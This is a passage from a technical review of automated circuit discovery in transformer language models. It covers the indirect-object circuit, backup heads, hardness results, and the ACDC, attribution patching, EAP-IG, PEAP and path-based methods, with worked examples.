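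In its usual role, an induction head would raise the logit of "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, its output signals the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with their outputs on other sentences. Changing the position reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as the same change to the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping the positions had less than 8 per cent of the effect. The evidence for this role is good, although Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode the position. They also skipped the weight check that Elhage and colleagues had used to confirm induction heads.

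Tracing the keys of the S-inhibition heads revealed three more heads with blurrier attention patterns. The researchers grouped head 0.10 with the duplicate-token heads, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 with the induction heads.

An induction head relies on an earlier head to mark "went" as the token that follows "John". The researchers used path patching with the induction heads' keys at "went" as receivers and found the previous-token heads 4.11 and 2.2, which also had the model's two highest previous-token scores on random text. They searched the induction heads' queries too, in case the induction heads used the pointer arithmetic described above, and found no significant effect.

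Wang and colleagues reached the induction heads by starting from the output, rather than choosing them in advance. From that point, the heads worked fully as endpoints, because Wang and colleagues knew the mechanism of induction heads from earlier work and could tell which input to trace and at which token.

Finally, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by ablating the three they had found all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the first search, starting from the logits, on the ablated model and found other heads that had taken over. They added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit, using a 2 per cent cut-off that they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like the originals.

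| Target of the search | Edges from earlier heads | Heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 144 | 3 name movers, 2 negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | 336 | 4 S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 360 | 2 duplicate-token heads, 2 induction heads |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | 360 | 1 duplicate-token head, 2 induction heads |
| Keys of the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 | 132 | 2 previous-token heads |
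| Logits, with the name movers ablated | 144 | 8 backup name movers |

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Most heads matter at only one token position, so the circuit covers 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position. The five rows before the final repeat add up to 1,332 edges, under 5 per cent of all edges between heads or from heads to logits. Path patching can reduce the number of tests further by treating several receivers as one group. For example, 120 tests cover every head that can feed the three name movers' queries, because no head after layer 9 can reach any of them.

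Wang and colleagues narrowed the search partly by judgement. They never searched the name movers' keys or values, and they left MLP layers out of the circuit. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together turned the logit difference negative, to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how the heads move information in a model that still needs its MLP layers.

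### Side branches, backups and badly chosen ends

Even when a researcher has correctly identified both ends of a connection, other paths may lead to the same endpoint. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured this in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. They took two induction heads as known and measured how much of the heads' effect on the model's predictions the standard account explains. In that account, the keys depend on the previous-token head, and the queries and values depend directly on the tokens. These paths explained 28.2 per cent of the effect on ordinary web text.

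They then added routes that the account leaves out:

- Some first-layer heads attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the token there. Letting the induction heads read these copies brought the figure to 48.6 per cent, even though the researchers dropped some other paths at the same time.
- Other first-layer heads attend to several recent tokens, so the induction heads can match a phrase of up to three tokens instead of a single one. This brought it to 55.2 per cent.
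- One of the two heads also raises the probability of tokens merely because they appeared earlier in the text, whatever came before them. Adding the paths for this habit, which the researchers call "parroting", brought the total to 73.5 per cent.

The test is strict because it compares the loss on every token and doesn't let errors in opposite directions cancel. Still, the familiar two-head circuit explained less than a third of what these heads do on real text. Choosing an induction head as an endpoint narrows the search to that head's inputs, but the head may have more than one function, and each can depend on different inputs.

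Backup heads cause a different problem, because a circuit can score well on the output metric without them. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads that has no backup or negative name movers. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the full circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, while the simpler one came within about 0.1. The simpler circuit is therefore better by this metric. Its gaps appear only when one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model. Without the name movers, the model still works because the backups take over, but the simpler circuit has no backups. The full circuit passed this check for whole classes of heads but failed it for some sets of heads that the researchers found by searching for failures. In the worst case, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87 per cent of the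 original logit difference.

The metric can also hide errors by averaging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues compare the circuit's average logit difference with the model's. A circuit whose logit difference is too high on some prompts and too low on others could therefore score well.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a majority vote among identical voters to explain why sufficiency tests miss redundant parts. Any majority of the voters reproduces the result exactly, so a search that prefers small circuits will leave out the rest, even though every voter takes part.

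Information can also take two routes through different positions. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined the indirect-object task in six models and located two small subspaces of the residual stream that carry the task information, one at the second "John" and one at the last token. It then removed one or both and measured how well the model still told the right name from the wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In five models, removing the subspace at the second "John" left a score of 0.76 to 0.88, removing the one at the last token left 0.72 to 0.97, and removing both left 0.55 or less. A search anchored at either position alone could miss part of the mechanism in those models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where removing the subspace at the second "John" was enough to reduce the score to 0.52. This fits the circuit of Wang and colleagues, in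 which the signals about the repeated name pass through that token. The result depends on how much one removes, since removing a larger subspace at a single position was also enough in some of the other models.

An endpoint can also be wrong. Someone who assumed that heads 5.5 and 6.9 always do ordinary induction might choose the logit of "went" as the metric. The search could then return a good circuit for predicting "went", but it wouldn't explain how the model finds "Mary". An endpoint from one model may also not suit another. In a first look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of these heads attend to the two names.

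Models can differ greatly even when they perform almost equally well. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to the task, while another run needed five. The two models had accuracies of 99 and 97 per cent.

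The input end also covers only the kinds of prompt that the researcher includes. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a failure outside that range. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. The prediction was right, but the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary". The original prompts contain no second "Mary", so the circuit does not cover this behaviour.

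### The hardest cases between two fixed ends

Fixing the input and output and then testing every possible circuit in between can avoid these gaps if there are few candidates. He et al. did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small and five similar models, using only the last token and the 14 most influential heads. They tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of these heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Each additional head doubles the number of subsets, so all 144 heads would give about 2 × 10⁴³.

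Fixing both ends of a circuit does not remove the worst-case difficulty of finding it. Adolfi and colleagues, whose hardness proofs for circuit search came up earlier, also studied a version with fixed ends. Given a multi-layer perceptron, one clean input, a set of corrupted inputs and a size limit k, the task is to find at most k neurons such that patching their clean activations into every corrupted run restores the clean output. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. It remains hard even if the network has few layers and k is small, in the sense that no algorithm can confine the faster-than-polynomial growth of its running time to those two quantities.

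NP-completeness also has a practical benefit, because any NP-complete problem can be translated into SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and SAT solvers often work well. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit belongs to a harder class when the circuit must match the network on every possible input. This translation is not expected to work for that class.

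The proofs assume that P differs from NP, and the results about small networks and circuits also assume that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ. Adolfi and colleagues do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic form of SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists hardness results that had depended on it. The refutation removes one argument for believing that FPT and W[1] differ but leaves the question open. The new algorithm also does not make SAT easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

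Adolfi and colleagues found that a more modest goal is feasible, which is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Such a circuit gives the right output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would make the output wrong, though others may be superfluous. If one removes the neurons of a network in a fixed order, the output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so at some point a single removal breaks it. To find such a point, one can test the network with half the neurons removed, keep whichever half of the sequence contains a break, and repeat. With 1,000 neurons this takes about ten tests. Adolfi and colleagues observe that ACDC, which tests components one at a time and removes each one if the behaviour hardly changes, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problem of finding a circuit with nothing superfluous.

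## Greedy edge removal with ACDC

Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. It was the first widely used program for finding circuits in transformers. ACDC works backward from the output and deletes every edge that hardly affects the model's predictions. The search is *greedy*, meaning that the program makes each choice immediately and never revisits it.

Other methods outperformed ACDC within months. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the importance of all edges at once from gradients, and on average their method matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that gradient-based scores and learned masks were best at locating circuits. Patching every edge exactly, which also makes ACDC slow,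 was practical for only the two smallest of their four language models.

Researchers still use ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose it in 2026 to extract 75 circuits from five models. In their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) argue that ACDC is valuable less for its algorithm than for the idea that a program can search for circuits and be tested on known ones.

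### The algorithm

ACDC needs a graph G of the model, a set of clean prompts with corrupted counterparts, and a threshold τ. It keeps a current subgraph H and puts stored corrupted values on every edge outside it. D(H) is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of H. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the activations. Set H to the whole graph, so that D(H) = 0.
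2. Sort the nodes from the output back to the embedding, so that each node comes after all the nodes it feeds.
3. Take the next node v. For each edge w → v into it, form H′ by removing that edge from H, and compute D(H′).
4. If D(H′) − D(H) < τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise, put the edge back. Then test the next edge.
5. Return H after the last node.

Working backwards from the output saves effort because once ACDC has removed all of a node's outgoing edges, the node can no longer affect the prediction, so ACDC can remove its incoming edges without testing them.

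Step 4 compares H′ with the current subgraph, which already lacks the edges deleted earlier. The result can therefore depend on the order of the tests, and small losses can add up. The rule guarantees only that the final divergence is below τ times the number of deleted edges. With 32,000 deletions, this bound guarantees almost nothing, so one has to measure the finished circuit separately.

Barez and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, which deletes an edge only if the metric changes by less than τ in either direction. The original rule also deletes edges whose removal brings H closer to the full model. Conmy and colleagues tried a two-sided rule on the indirect-object task and found it much less effective.

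### A four-node example

Suppose a model consists of an embedding, an early head A, a later head B and an output that chooses between two tokens. These four nodes have six edges. The embedding puts out 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the rest of the model computes

A = embedding

B = 2.5 · A + 0.2 · embedding

logit difference = B + 0.2 · A + 0.1 · embedding.

On the clean prompt the logit difference is 3, which gives the right token a probability of 95 per cent. On the corrupted prompt every value is 0. With τ = 0.01, ACDC proceeds as follows:

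| Edge tested | Logit difference without it | KL before | KL without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.3 | 0 | 0.378 | Keep |
| A → output | 2.8 | 0 | 0.001 | Delete |
| Embedding → output | 2.7 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Delete |
| A → B | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.417 | Keep |
| Embedding → B | 2.5 | 0.002 | 0.007 | Delete |
| Embedding → A | 0 | 0.007 | 0.502 | Keep |

The circuit that remains is embedding → A → B → output, with a logit difference of 2.5. A threshold of 0.003 would also have kept the edge from the embedding to B. With a threshold of 0.4, ACDC would have deleted B → output in the first test and then everything else. There is no rule for choosing the right threshold, so Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with a range of them.

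### Cost in forward passes

The example takes eight forward passes, one on each prompt and one for each edge. By the same count, GPT-2 Small needs up to 32,493 passes per pair of prompts. Because ACDC tests each edge once, the number of passes grows roughly quadratically with the number of nodes, although Syed and colleagues write that the growth is exponential.

Conmy and colleagues report that a run on the indirect-object task, with 50 prompts and without splitting heads into queries, keys and values, took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Bhaskar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ACDC could not handle more than a few hundred examples or models with billions of parameters. The largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues searched with ACDC has 1.4 billion parameters.

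Discarding most edges with a fast method first can reduce the computation ACDC needs. Syed and colleagues did this on a small model that completes Python documentation, removing edges with their gradient scores and then running ACDC on the rest. The combination matched the hand-found circuit better than the gradient scores alone did.

### Greater-Than

ACDC's best-known result is on Greater-Than, a task of comparing years that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied by hand in GPT-2 Small. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit they had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. One route runs from the first MLP layer through heads in the middle layers to late MLP layers.

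The search therefore included no false edges, but it found only about a quarter of the 262 edges in the version of the hand-found circuit that Conmy and colleagues used for comparison. Some of the edges it missed may be unnecessary, since the researchers built this version by connecting every component in one group to every component in the next.

The run also used the task's own metric, the probability difference, instead of KL divergence, with τ = 0.01585. The 68-edge circuit is a good result, but this setting was unreliable overall. Over the full range of thresholds, ACDC scored 0.46 with the probability difference and 0.85 with KL divergence, on a recovery score where 1 is a perfect match with the hand-found circuit.

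### Induction as a test task

Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on induction, in the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had analysed. The model's graph has 305 edges. They used 40 web-text sequences of 300 tokens, each containing repeated pairs of the form A B … A B, and measured KL divergence only where the model predicts the second B.

The search started from these predictions. ACDC received no list of induction heads or attention scores, and the algorithm does not look for an induction pattern. With τ = 0.5623, it returned a circuit containing the model's two known induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, and the previous-token head 0.0. The known heads served only to check the result.

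An early version of ACDC also found an induction head by searching back from the output. Conmy's *Automatic patching for discovering circuits* describes a search on the indirect-object task that began at the last token and kept connections that changed the logit difference by more than 7 per cent. The search found name movers, the S-inhibition head 8.6, and the link from the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5.

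On the two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older pruning methods they had adapted for circuits. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep, and Head Importance Score for Pruning ranks components by gradients. When zeros replaced the removed activations, ACDC had a slight advantage for circuits of more than about 20 edges, where none of the other methods' circuits had both as few edges and as low a divergence. ACDC also did better overall when corrupted activations were used as the replacements.

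The comparison favours ACDC in one respect, because the other two methods select whole components, and all the edges between the selected components are counted. ACDC's result also depended on the order of its tests. The researchers tested the heads in each layer from the highest number to the lowest in their other experiments, but on induction they got better results going from lowest to highest.

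They then repeated the test on a network whose trained weights they had shuffled so that it could no longer do induction. A search should find no good circuit in such a network. The two older methods still found subgraphs that partly imitated the original model's predictions, especially when activations were zeroed, while ACDC was less prone to this.

### Redundant and distributed heads

Suppose two heads put out x and y, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later MLP layer computes

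1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head is active. When ACDC removes x, the result is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so it deletes that edge. Removing y as well gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so the edge from y stays. If ACDC had tested y first, x would have survived instead. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer of this kind, and ACDC found only one of its two heads.

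Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate the behaviour needs all the inputs, and in an ADDER gate their effects add up. A search that inserts corrupted values misses part of an OR gate, and one that restores clean values misses part of an AND gate, so Chen and colleagues combine the two. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task needs.

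ACDC can entirely miss a behaviour that is spread evenly over many heads. Conmy gives the example of five heads that each add 1 to the output, with a threshold of 2. Removing any one head lowers the output by only 1, which is below the threshold, so the search finds no relevant edges, even though the output is 5 with all the heads and 0 without them.

This failure is less severe with KL divergence, because each removal raises the divergence more than the last as the model becomes less certain. If the five heads each add 1 to the logit difference between two tokens, removing them one by one raises the divergence by 0.005, 0.024, 0.072, 0.180 and 0.373. With τ = 0.05, ACDC would delete the first two heads it tested and keep the other three. The circuit would work fairly well, but it would suggest a difference between heads that all do the same thing.

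### Heads that work against the answer

The indirect-object circuit contains negative name mover heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. If ACDC tries to maximise the logit difference, deleting one of these heads improves the score, so ACDC always removes it. Conmy and colleagues found none of these heads with that metric at any threshold.

Deleting the negative name mover heads moves the predictions away from the model's own, which raises the KL divergence, so ACDC should tend to keep them. In practice, it kept them only at very low thresholds. With τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, but none were negative name movers. With τ = 0.00398, it found the negative name movers, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

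### Sensitivity to the metric and the corrupted data

A four-layer model that completes Python documentation shows how much the metric and threshold matter. The model has to name the next argument of a function, and the logit difference compares the right name with wrong ones. Conmy and colleagues obtained these circuits:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
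| Hand-found circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the hand-found one, but both have a negative logit difference. On average, they give a wrong name a higher logit than the right one, whereas the full model does the opposite. When ACDC searched with the logit difference, it found a 98-edge circuit with a positive one. On the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, however, ACDC recovered the known circuits better with KL divergence.

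ACDC's results also depend on the replacement activations. On the documentation task, with the same metric and τ = 0.067, using zeros instead of corrupted activations gave a circuit with 177 edges and a much worse logit difference of −2.9. But zeros worked better on two small transformers whose circuits were known exactly because a program called Tracr had compiled them from code. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted activations. On these models the researchers also had to randomise the position information in the corrupted prompts, or ACDC would have missed every component that uses only position.

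Even with the same settings, a new sample of prompts can change the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each model and type of prompt, on a task that requires copying from an earlier sequence. The circuits had different edges but carried out the same computation. An edge that appears in only one run is therefore weak evidence about how the model works.

### Searching over whole paths

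When ACDC tests an edge, it affects every path through that edge. In the four-node example, deleting B → output lowers the logit difference by 2.7. Of this, 2.5 comes from the path embedding → A → B → output and 0.2 from embedding → B → output. Testing the edge measures only the total drop, so it cannot separate the two paths' contributions.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, short for Isolating Path Effects, search for complete paths from the embedding to the logits. To remove a path through nodes a, b and c, they calculate how the output of each node changes:

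Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c).

Here f is the function a node computes and x is its ordinary input on the clean prompt. Adding Δc to the final residual stream gives the prediction without this path. Every other path keeps its clean values, and only the nodes on this path need recomputing. Setting Δa = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a) swaps in a corrupted prompt x′ instead of removing the path.

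The number of paths grows exponentially with model size, so IPE also works backwards from the logits. It extends a partial path by one node only if that path's contribution is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 in the four-node example, it would keep B → output (2.7), then A → B → output (2.5), and finally the full path from the embedding (2.5). This assumes that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path it extends, which may not be true. If two paths through B added 2 and −2, they would cancel, and the search would drop both.

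On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, IPE recovered 97.5 per cent of the nodes and 47.6 per cent of the edges in the hand-found circuit. These figures don't count any extra components it picked up. With corrupted prompts, its circuits matched the model's behaviour as closely as those from exact edge patching, both at a distance of 0.02, where 0 is best.

On Qwen-2.5, a model with more layers, the distance was 0.57, compared with 0.72 for random circuits and 0.01 for the best gradient-based method. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges. It would find more with a lower threshold, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls, so the method is not yet suitable for much larger models.

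### Removing directions inside heads

A path or edge between whole heads can still hide several operations. In the documentation model, for example, one head does two jobs at different token positions, but ACDC's graph has only one node for it.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) applied greedy removal to parts of heads. Their task was two-hop induction, in which a model looks up one token and uses the result for a second lookup. If the text contains "B C" and "A B" and ends in "A", the answer is C. They trained transformers with five layers, one head per layer and no MLP layers.

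Their search removes *directions* in the weights instead of edges. Each direction stands for one simple action, such as attending to the previous position or matching the current token with one that an earlier head copied. The theory behind the method gives 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 possible directions for the five heads and 64 for the output, 1,428 in total. The researchers first reduce the trained weights to a combination of these directions, then remove them one at a time.

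Unlike ACDC, which applies a threshold to each edge, the search looks in each round for the direction whose removal raises the loss least, and stops when even that removal would push the total loss over a set limit. Many small increases in loss therefore cannot build up unnoticed, as they can in ACDC. However, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of directions. Starting with 1,428 directions, the search could need about 1.02 million tests, compared with 1,428 if it tested each direction once. A shortcut accepts any removal that leaves the loss within 1 per cent of its current value, and the search takes minutes on one graphics processor.

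Musat and colleagues report the accuracy of two models at each stage:

| Parts of the model kept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Directions that survived the search | 0.922 (7 directions) | 0.844 (5 directions) |
| The four expected directions only | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The four expected directions form a standard two-hop circuit. One attends to the previous token, two perform the lookups, and one outputs the answer. The first model also had three helper directions and the second had one. These reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. The paper's main text calls their effect on accuracy marginal, but in the first model they raise it from 0.594 to 0.922.

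Two of the first model's helpers and the second model's only helper are in heads that also perform an expected step. A search over whole heads could find these heads but not separate their two roles. The finer search depends on a list of possible actions that the researchers derived for a particular class of tasks under simplifying assumptions, such as orthogonal token embeddings. No such list exists for the full range of what a model like GPT-2 does.

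## Scoring all edges in a few passes

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge it tests. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda showed how to estimate the results of all these tests at once from the metric's gradient, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are badly wrong for some edges, and most later methods try to improve them without losing much of the speed.

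### From a patch to a slope

Suppose an edge carries the activation z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one. Patching puts z′ in place of z and measures how far the metric M moves. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates M by a straight line through its value at z:

M(z′) ≈ M(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇M(z).

The gradient ∇M(z) gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in z. Subtracting M(z) from both sides leaves the estimated effect of the patch, which is the change in activation times the gradient. The estimate is exact if the metric is linear between z and z′.

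Syed and colleagues applied this to edges and called the method *edge attribution patching* (EAP). The score of the edge from node u to node v is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM,

where ∇ᵥM is the gradient with respect to the input of v. All edges into v share this gradient, because v's input is the sum of what they carry and a small change has the same effect whichever edge delivers it. GPT-2 Small therefore needs only 157 activation differences, one for each term in the residual stream, and 445 gradients, one for each query, key, value and MLP input and one for the logits. Multiplying the right pairs gives all 32,491 scores. Three passes supply the numbers:

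1. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt stores every z′.
2. A forward pass on the clean prompt stores every z and computes the metric.
3. A backward pass from the metric to the embedding computes every gradient on the way, as in ordinary training.

Nanda estimates the speedup from attribution patching for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at each position would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward one, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

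### The metric as the endpoint

The metric is the output end of this search because the backward pass starts there. Replacing "are minus is" with another logit difference changes every gradient and can change every score. The pair of prompts sets the input end. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, the difference is zero, so its outgoing edges score zero regardless of the gradient.

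KL divergence from the model's own clean predictions is a popular metric, but it doesn't work with EAP. It is zero on the clean prompt, which is its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task metrics such as the logit difference.

Scoring edges by their effect on the output also seems to favour components close to it. Syed and colleagues grouped the edges of the indirect-object circuit by the type of head they start from. Edges from name movers had mostly negative scores, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference. Edges from negative name movers had mostly positive scores, and the scores of edges from induction, previous-token, duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads were centred on zero.

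### Saturation and averaged gradients

A slope at one point can be misleading when the metric levels off. Let the metric be min(a, 1), where the activation a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching changes the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. The estimate depends on where one takes the gradient:

| Where the gradient comes from | Gradient | Times the change of 2 |
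|---|---|---|
| Clean end, a = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted end, a = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of the two ends | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average of five points, a = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average over the whole path from 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

EAP uses the slope at the clean end and would miss this activation, while Nanda's original version uses the slope at the corrupted end and would count it double. Averaging the slope along the path gives the right answer, because a function's average slope between two points, multiplied by the distance between them, equals its total change.

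Hanna and colleagues built this idea into EAP-IG, named after an older technique called integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and average the gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(corrupted + (k/m)(clean − corrupted)), for k = 1 to m.

With m = 1 step, this is EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which takes about five times as long as EAP. They found that three steps would have been enough. Blended prompts also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is no longer zero at those prompts. The average is still only an approximation inside a network, because the blend moves the embeddings in a straight line, but a later activation may follow a curve while every other activation also changes.

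That simultaneous change can help. In the OR gate described earlier, two heads output x and y, and a later layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). At the clean values x = y = 1 the function is flat, so EAP scores both heads at zero. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each head scores 0.5. EAP-IG would find both heads, whereas ACDC keeps only one.

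Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of every edge on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. When the task was to name a capital city's country, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits by at least 0.2 at every size. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP gave too low a score to the crucial edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer. But EAP-IG fell short of exact patching on the indirect-object task with the logit difference, where the faithfulness of both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while that of exact patching soon passed 0.8.

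Much of EAP-IG's gain may come from taking the gradient at a second point. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients at just the clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG beat this method only on verb agreement.

### Poor estimates, useful rankings

EAP's scores are rough estimates of the exact patching effects, even when the circuits it finds are good. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in those effects and overstated the importance of edges by a factor of about two. In the outliers they examined, the edge came from the embedding, and the metric departed from EAP's linear approximation as they moved the activation towards its corrupted value.

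Bayat Makou and colleagues explain EAP's success by noting that a circuit depends more on the order of the edges than on the size of their scores. The results of Hanna and colleagues support a narrower claim, that order matters mainly among the top edges, because most of the 32,491 edges have little effect. EAP reproduced the exact ranking of all edges better than EAP-IG did. EAP-IG agreed better only among roughly the top 50, yet its circuits were often more faithful.

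Nanda recommends using the scores to generate hypotheses and then checking the highest ones by real patching. An irrelevant edge with a high score then requires one extra test, but an important edge with a score near zero is never tested. The approximation works better for small pieces of the model. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of single heads and bad for the whole residual stream.

### From scores to a connected circuit

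Syed and colleagues sort the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top k, which can leave disconnected pieces. In the four-node example used for ACDC, with the logit difference as the metric, the absolute scores are 2.7 for embedding → A and B → output, 2.5 for A → B, and at most 0.2 for the other three edges. Keeping the top two removes A → B, the edge that links them. Node A then cannot affect the output, and node B receives only corrupted input, so neither node contributes anything.

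Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search to avoid some of these loose ends:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the largest score in absolute terms, along with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has n edges.

Every node in the result has a path to the logits but may not have one from the embedding. In the example, n = 2 gives A → B → output, which is connected but receives no clean input. Starting the search from the embedding would guarantee a path from the embedding but not one to the logits. Hanna and colleagues therefore delete nodes without parents or children after the search, and repeat this until no such nodes remain. On verb agreement, this clean-up removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

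Because the search uses the absolute values of the scores, it can keep components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers that ACDC removed when it maximised the logit difference.

### Scores at separate positions

EAP sums each edge's scores over all token positions before ranking the edges, so positive and negative scores can cancel. An edge that scores 10 at one token and −9 at another totals 1, and ranks below an edge that scores 0.5 at each of four tokens, which totals 2. Summing can also favour an edge with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position.

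Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested how much cancellation between positions and a bias towards small, widespread effects change the ranking of edges. Their paper, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. To test for cancellation, they ranked the edges once by signed totals over positions and once using absolute values, which cannot cancel. The two lists of the top 1 per cent differed in 17.1 per cent of their edges, compared with 3.9 per cent when only the sample of prompts changed. A similar test for the bias gave 17.5 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent.

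PEAP gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also adds edges between positions, since an attention head reads keys and values from earlier tokens. To score one of these, PEAP swaps in a single corrupted query, key or value, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient there. It therefore computes the softmax exactly and estimates only the head's effect on the rest of the model. This should help with induction heads, whose saturated softmax can make a plain gradient too small to reflect a key's importance.

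Treating positions separately is harder when prompts differ in length. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is one word, but another prompt may have "Black Plague" in its place. Haklay and colleagues define a *schema*, a list of labelled spans such as "subject" that every prompt contains in the same order. They score edges between real tokens, add up the scores for each pair of spans, average over prompts and build the circuit on the spans. To test the circuit, they expand each span back into its tokens. Scores can still cancel within a span, so broad spans bring back some of the original problem.

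On Greater-Than, with 500 prompts for the search and 500 for testing, PEAP found circuits that were as faithful as position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Position-blind circuits are large because they must include each of their edges at every position. Haklay and colleagues also had language models write and apply the schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas.

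### Splitting activations without gradients

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed rules instead of slopes. The method splits each activation into a relevant part β, which comes from a chosen source head, and an irrelevant part γ, so that β + γ is the real activation. At the source, γ is the head's average output over a dataset and β is the deviation from that average. The rules then carry both parts forward through each operation.

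For a linear layer the rule multiplies each part by the weights and divides the bias in proportion to the results. If the relevant part comes to 3, the irrelevant part to 1 and the bias is 0.4, the new parts are 3.3 and 1.1. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it has mixed terms:

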